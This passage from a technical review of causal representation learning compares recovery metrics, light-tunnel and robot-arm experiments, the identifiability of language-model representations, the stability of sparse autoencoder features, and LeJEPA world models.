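The correlation between a standard normal variable and its cube is 3/√15, or about 0.77. The second encoder, which outputs cubed variables, therefore has a lower Pearson MCC than the third, even though the second achieves element-wise recovery and the third mixes the variables. Linear R² gives the same misleading ranking. Only Spearman MCC ranks the second encoder above the third, and nonlinear R² does not distinguish between any of the three encoders.

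A recovery score can be interpreted only alongside a statement of what the method should recover. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, uses the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) where its theory guarantees recovery of individual variables, and R² where it guarantees recovery of only a subspace.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) showed in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that a score can mislead even when it is the right one for the equivalence class. They tested scores on artificial encoders whose faults they knew. One problem is correlation between the true variables. Suppose the learned coordinates are Z₁ + 0.5Z₂ and Z₂ + 0.5Z₁. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the same mixture scores 0.99, because each variable already resembles the other. Such correlation is normal in causal representation learning,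 which mostly deals with variables that influence each other.

R² is less sensitive to this kind of mixing, but *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) argues that R² measures only whether a variable is predictable. In the earlier example where room light equals daylight plus lamplight, a code containing only the daylight would have an R² of 0.5 for the room light.

Joshi and colleagues also found that chance alone can produce a respectable MCC when there are many coordinates and few samples. By their formula, an encoder that outputs 1,000 random numbers would score between 0.3 and 0.4 on 100 observations. A third score, DCI disentanglement, measures whether each learned coordinate helps predict only one true variable. An encoder that had lost nine out of ten variables received a perfect score on this measure.

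An encoder can omit a variable without losing information if the variables it keeps determine the missing one. In an electrical circuit, for example, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so an encoder that keeps only temperature and current loses nothing. None of the scores examined can reliably distinguish this harmless compression from an omission that loses information.

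### When a linear score is justified

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) connects the choice of score to the causal mechanisms. It looks for a small causal model that summarises many measured variables, such as genes or artificial neurons. Each latent factor is a function of some measured variables and influences others.

Let Z = X₁ + X₂ and X₃ = 2Z + U, where only the Xs are measured. We could replace Z with Z' = (X₁ + X₂)³ and set X₃ = 2∛Z' + U. The reparameterisation lemma allows any invertible transformation of each factor, provided that the variables the factor influences first undo the transformation. The measured variables then behave in the same way, including under interventions on them.

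To exclude the cube, the modeller has to assume something about the mechanisms. Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor is a weighted sum of its measured causes plus a constant, and that each factor has at least one measured variable that no other factor influences. For real-valued variables and a known graph, they prove that each factor is then determined up to a change of unit and origin. This rules out the cube of X₁ + X₂, which is not a weighted sum. They obtain similar results by assuming instead that the factors' effects are linear. Without some such assumption, a Pearson MCC below 1 may reflect a distortion that the data cannot rule out.

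In their simulations, the average Pearson MCC was 0.83 over 13 settings in which at least one of the two kinds of mechanism was linear. When both were nonlinear, it fell to 0.63. A score based on a more general measure of dependence was higher in that case, at 0.79 with 64 measured variables and 0.70 with 16. Some of the apparent loss of information was therefore probably nonlinear distortion of the recovered variables, though neither score suggests perfect recovery.

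As a baseline for the 0.83, the team also computed the MCC after randomly rotating the true factors, which mixes them thoroughly. In six settings where the method had scored between 0.73 and 0.93, the rotated factors still scored between 0.64 and 0.70. In the worst of the six, rotation lowered the score only from 0.73 to 0.68, which is less than the variation between test graphs. An MCC of 0.7 is therefore close to what mixed-up factors would get here, and does not mean that the method has recovered 70% of the structure.

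### Five known causes in a light tunnel

Researchers usually test a method on data simulated to satisfy its assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses data from a physical apparatus. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs sits at one end of a tunnel. Its light passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera, and other sensors measure light intensity, electric current and the angles of the polarisers.

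The five causes to recover are the brightness of the lamp's three colours and the angles of the two polarisers. A computer sets them, so the team knew their true values and could make them influence each other as each method required. The generator, which turns these settings into photographs, is a real physical system, though a simple one by the standards of this field. Apart from overexposed areas, pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the lamp settings, and the polarisers dim the light according to the squared cosine of the angle between them. Each polariser's own angle can be determined from reflections off its frame. A small network trained on the true values predicted the five causes from the photographs with an R² of 0.976.

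The team tried three methods, each representing a different kind of data:

- A contrastive method compared 10,000 ordinary photographs with 10,000 from each of five interventions, one per cause. It assumes a linear Gaussian causal model and a nonlinear generator without noise.
- A multiview method looked for whatever the photographs shared with other sensor readings.
- CITRIS, a method for time series, used a sequence of 100,000 observations, with a record of which cause an intervention had changed at each step.

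To find out why a method failed, the team replaced the tunnel with a noise-free simulator and reran the method on the same settings. The table gives the results for the first and third methods. The graph error is the number of wrong arrows, with a reversed arrow counted twice.

| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: graph error | 7.6 | 2.0 |
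| CITRIS: average R² for the matching latent group | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a non-matching group | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where its five runs also produced very different graphs. Since the settings, interventions and number of images were the same, the difference must come from the generator. The real generator is noisy. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, and the polarisers' positions change the relative strength of this flicker and the camera's noise, so a single additive noise term does not describe the images. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the generator. But the simulator also smoothed out some fine reflections, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of noise.

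CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. On average, the latent group it assigned to a cause explained only about a tenth of that cause's variation.

The multiview method recovered the colours from what the photographs shared with the light and current sensors, even though different colour settings can produce similar readings on those sensors, which violates an assumption of the method's theory. In a search over training settings, typical R² values were about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. The method failed on the polarisers, even though the theory's conditions held and the second view was a reading of the angle. The encoder for that reading learned the angle, but the encoder for the photographs did not.

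The same search illustrates the complaint about R². When the colours were the target, the second polariser's angle had an R² of about 0.6, simply because the team had made angles and colours depend on each other. When that angle was itself the target, its R² was typically about 0.4.

Gamella and colleagues stress that a method that passed this test might still fail elsewhere. The test also provides no evidence about whether real causes follow the assumed causal models, because the team programmed the relations between the five settings.

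### Recovering a robot's joints as a block

A method that cannot recover latent variables individually may still recover them as a group. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) define the active block as all the latent variables targeted by at least one intervention. They prove that the block is recoverable as a whole even if the interventions are soft, have unknown targets and affect several variables at once. The block must contain all the direct causes of its members, and the interventions must change the scores (the gradients of the log density) in enough different directions to span the block. The theorem also assumes independent samples and a known number of latent variables.

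Tests of the approach used images of a simulated robot arm with six joints, seen by two cameras. The first experiment met the stricter conditions for recovering each joint separately. The typical error was about 7 degrees for the second joint and 27 degrees for the third. RoboPEPP, a supervised method, did slightly better on four of the six joints when it had labels for 5% of the images. With all the labels, its typical error was at most about 6 degrees.

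The causal method used no labels in training, but the team later used 1,000 labelled poses to convert its coordinates into angles with a linear map. The theory allows each coordinate to be a nonlinear function of its angle, so some of the remaining error may come from the conversion.

The second experiment used videos of the arm moving towards a goal. Each dataset favoured movement of one joint, but the others moved too. Consecutive frames were nearly identical, and the network had more coordinates than the arm had joints. Together, these features broke all the main conditions of the theorem. The method reserved some coordinates for the active block and penalised any sign that the interventions affected the other coordinates.

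With 32 coordinates, the reserved block explained 61% of the variation in the true joint angles, compared with 23% for a network trained only to reconstruct its input. All 32 coordinates together explained less of the variation with the penalty (67%) than without it (77%), so the penalty had moved information about the angles into the block without adding any.

Compressing the images, before the causal part of the method began, reduced the explained share to 77%. The second network lost another 10 percentage points, and 6 more ended up outside the block. Better compression might therefore improve the result more than a better theorem about interventions. The score does not measure whether the joints were separate within the block, and the theorem does not guarantee that they would be.

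### Why language models might share representations

A language model can predict very well even if nobody designed latent variables for it, so researchers have asked whether models that predict well at least learn similar representations. In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder and co-workers showed that, for a broad class of models, those that make the same predictions have the same representations up to a linear map. This theorem underlies the earlier warning about models with nearly equal distributions.

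In a language model of this kind, the probability of a next token y (a word or part of one) after the text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) and g(y) are the model's vectors for the text and the token. Comparing y with a reference token y₀ cancels the constant of proportionality:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose the vectors have one dimension, and the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" after some text are 1. One model might have f = 2 and a difference of 0.5 between its two token values, while another has f = 1 and a difference of 1. The token values do not depend on the text, so if the models agree on the log-odds after every text, f is always twice as large in the first model. With M dimensions, M such comparisons give M linear equations. If the token vectors vary enough to make these equations solvable, one invertible matrix converts f in one model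 into f in the other.

Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition on the tokens easy to satisfy, since GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The result covers only the last representation before the output. It also leaves individual coordinates undetermined, so coordinate 12 may track the grammatical subject in one model but not in another.

Trained models never match perfectly. In the construction with shuffled output vectors described earlier, lengthening those vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at about 0.001 or below throughout.

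The evidence from trained networks is less extreme. Two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers mentioned earlier had almost equal test losses and a canonical correlation of 0.55. One placed its cluster of trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. But the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so they illustrate nearly equal performance more than nearly equal predictions.

KL divergence is insensitive to such differences because it gives little weight to improbable outcomes. If one model assigns a token a probability of one in a million and another assigns it one in a billion, the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but this adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence.

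Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, measure the distance between two models' logits, the values f(x)·g(y) that each model converts into probabilities. They prove that when the logits vary enough in every direction of the representation, a small distance implies that the two models' representations are nearly linearly related.

A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance, but only if no probability falls below some minimum τ:

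(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With ten classes and τ = 0.1, a divergence of 0.0001 keeps the squared distance below about 0.02. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, and the same divergence allows a squared distance of more than 2,000. The guarantee is then useless, and the dependence on τ cannot be improved much.

This matters for distillation, where a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher, usually by minimising KL divergence. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to match the teacher's logits instead kept more of its linear structure, including visual concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher. Language models are normally trained on an objective equivalent to minimising KL divergence from the data, so the exact theorem cannot explain why two of them would have similar representations in practice.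 Wider networks agreed more closely in the earlier experiments, but they were trained only on small classification problems.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Many researchers want individual features, which a shared linear map does not provide. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find them by approximating a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which researchers then try to interpret.

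The true features of a language model are unknown, so an ordinary MCC can't be computed. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes the usual substitute of comparing the features learned in two training runs with different random seeds. High agreement is necessary for the features to be unique, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because both runs can learn the same wrong features.

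The first large comparisons were discouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights, to see which features reappeared. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features, and two features counted as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's work, but this does not show an improvement, because the model, the dictionary size and the way of counting were all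 different.

The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more often to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the language model's predictions. But they were not random, since the unstable features from one run together spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another.

An artificial example shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. A feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. The autoencoders therefore recovered the features in the plane block-wise but not element-wise. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this effect explains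 every unstable feature in a real model.

An older type of autoencoder, which enforces sparsity by penalising the total activity of the features, had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but reconstructed the layer less accurately. This stability may only reflect a stronger inductive bias that leads every run to the same arbitrary choice.

Stability across runs was still a useful check. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most features did not reappear from one run to another, although automatic methods could still explain them convincingly. An untrained network has no learned concepts to explain, so stability was a better check here than whether a feature had a convincing explanation.

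### Predictive world models

A world model is a representation that an AI system can use to predict and plan. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that trains an encoder to give similar codes to two related views, such as nearby video frames. The method also pushes the overall distribution of codes towards independent standard normals, to prevent the encoder from giving everything the same code.

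They assume that the true latent variables are themselves independent standard normals and change over time by

Z' = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh standard normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. The best possible encoder then recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. The reason is that bending a variable makes it harder to predict. If ρ = 0.9, a linear function of the latent variables has a correlation of 0.9 between views, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. An encoder that wants the most similar codes must therefore avoid curvature.

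Klindt and colleagues prove that, among independent latent variables with additive noise and a stable distribution, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. In linear independent component analysis, by contrast, the variables cannot all be separated if more than one is Gaussian. The recovered variables may still be rotated, as in factor analysis, but this does not affect a planner that uses only distances.

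With artificial data that met the assumptions, R² exceeded 0.999 for up to 1,024 latent variables. With images of a simulated two-joint arm, R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles were drawn from the assumed Gaussian process. When the angles came from the movements of a trained controller, the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the learned code.

That last score measures how well the angles predict the code, which is the reverse of the usual direction. Predicting the angles from the code gave scores of up to 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other, with views eight frames apart. So the code contained much of the information about the angles, but also a good deal that was not linear in them. This difference affected planning. Following straight lines in the code from a starting position to a goal produced paths about as short as those planned with the true angles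 when the encoder was trained on Gaussian data, but longer paths with the other encoder.

### Violated assumptions, finite data and imperfect optimisation

A poor score can have at least three causes. The data may violate an assumption of the theorem, there may be too little data, or training may end with a suboptimal encoder. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

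The evidence is clearest for violated assumptions. In the light tunnel, replacing the real generator with a noise-free one was enough to make the contrastive method work. Tuning was not enough, as the method's average R² on the real data stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of training settings. The two-joint arm provides a second controlled comparison, because the images came from the same renderer and only the distribution of movements changed. But the controller broke several assumptions at once, since its movements were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and the angles wrapped around at their limits.

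Too little data can also ruin recovery, as in the earlier simulations by Varıcı and colleagues with only 100 samples. None of the reported light-tunnel tests varied the number of images, so a shortage of data could have contributed to those failures. Gerasimov and colleagues did vary the amount of data for the sparse autoencoders, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. More data of the same kind would probably not remove the rest, as expected if several dictionaries fit about equally well.

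Imperfect optimisation is harder to demonstrate. When the arm's movements were Gaussian but ρ was only 0.3, R² was 0.67. The theorem holds for every ρ between 0 and 1, so the movements satisfied its assumptions, and the low score must have resulted from either the training or the finite sample. In the test with 1,024 latent variables, another training objective, InfoNCE, reached only 0.72 with the same kind of data and encoder. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to a fixed setting in the objective, which longer training would not correct.

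The multiview method's failure on the polarisers remains unexplained. The same image encoder, trained on the true angles, predicted them with an R² of 0.993, so the photographs contained the information and the network could extract it. The method did about as badly on simulated data, so noise in the images was not the main problem. The remaining possible causes are the objective, the training procedure and the amount of data. Evaluating the method's objective on the encoder trained on the true angles could narrow these down. If that encoder scored better than the one the method had found, the cause would be the optimiser. If it scored worse, even perfect optimisation on those data would not have recovered the angles.
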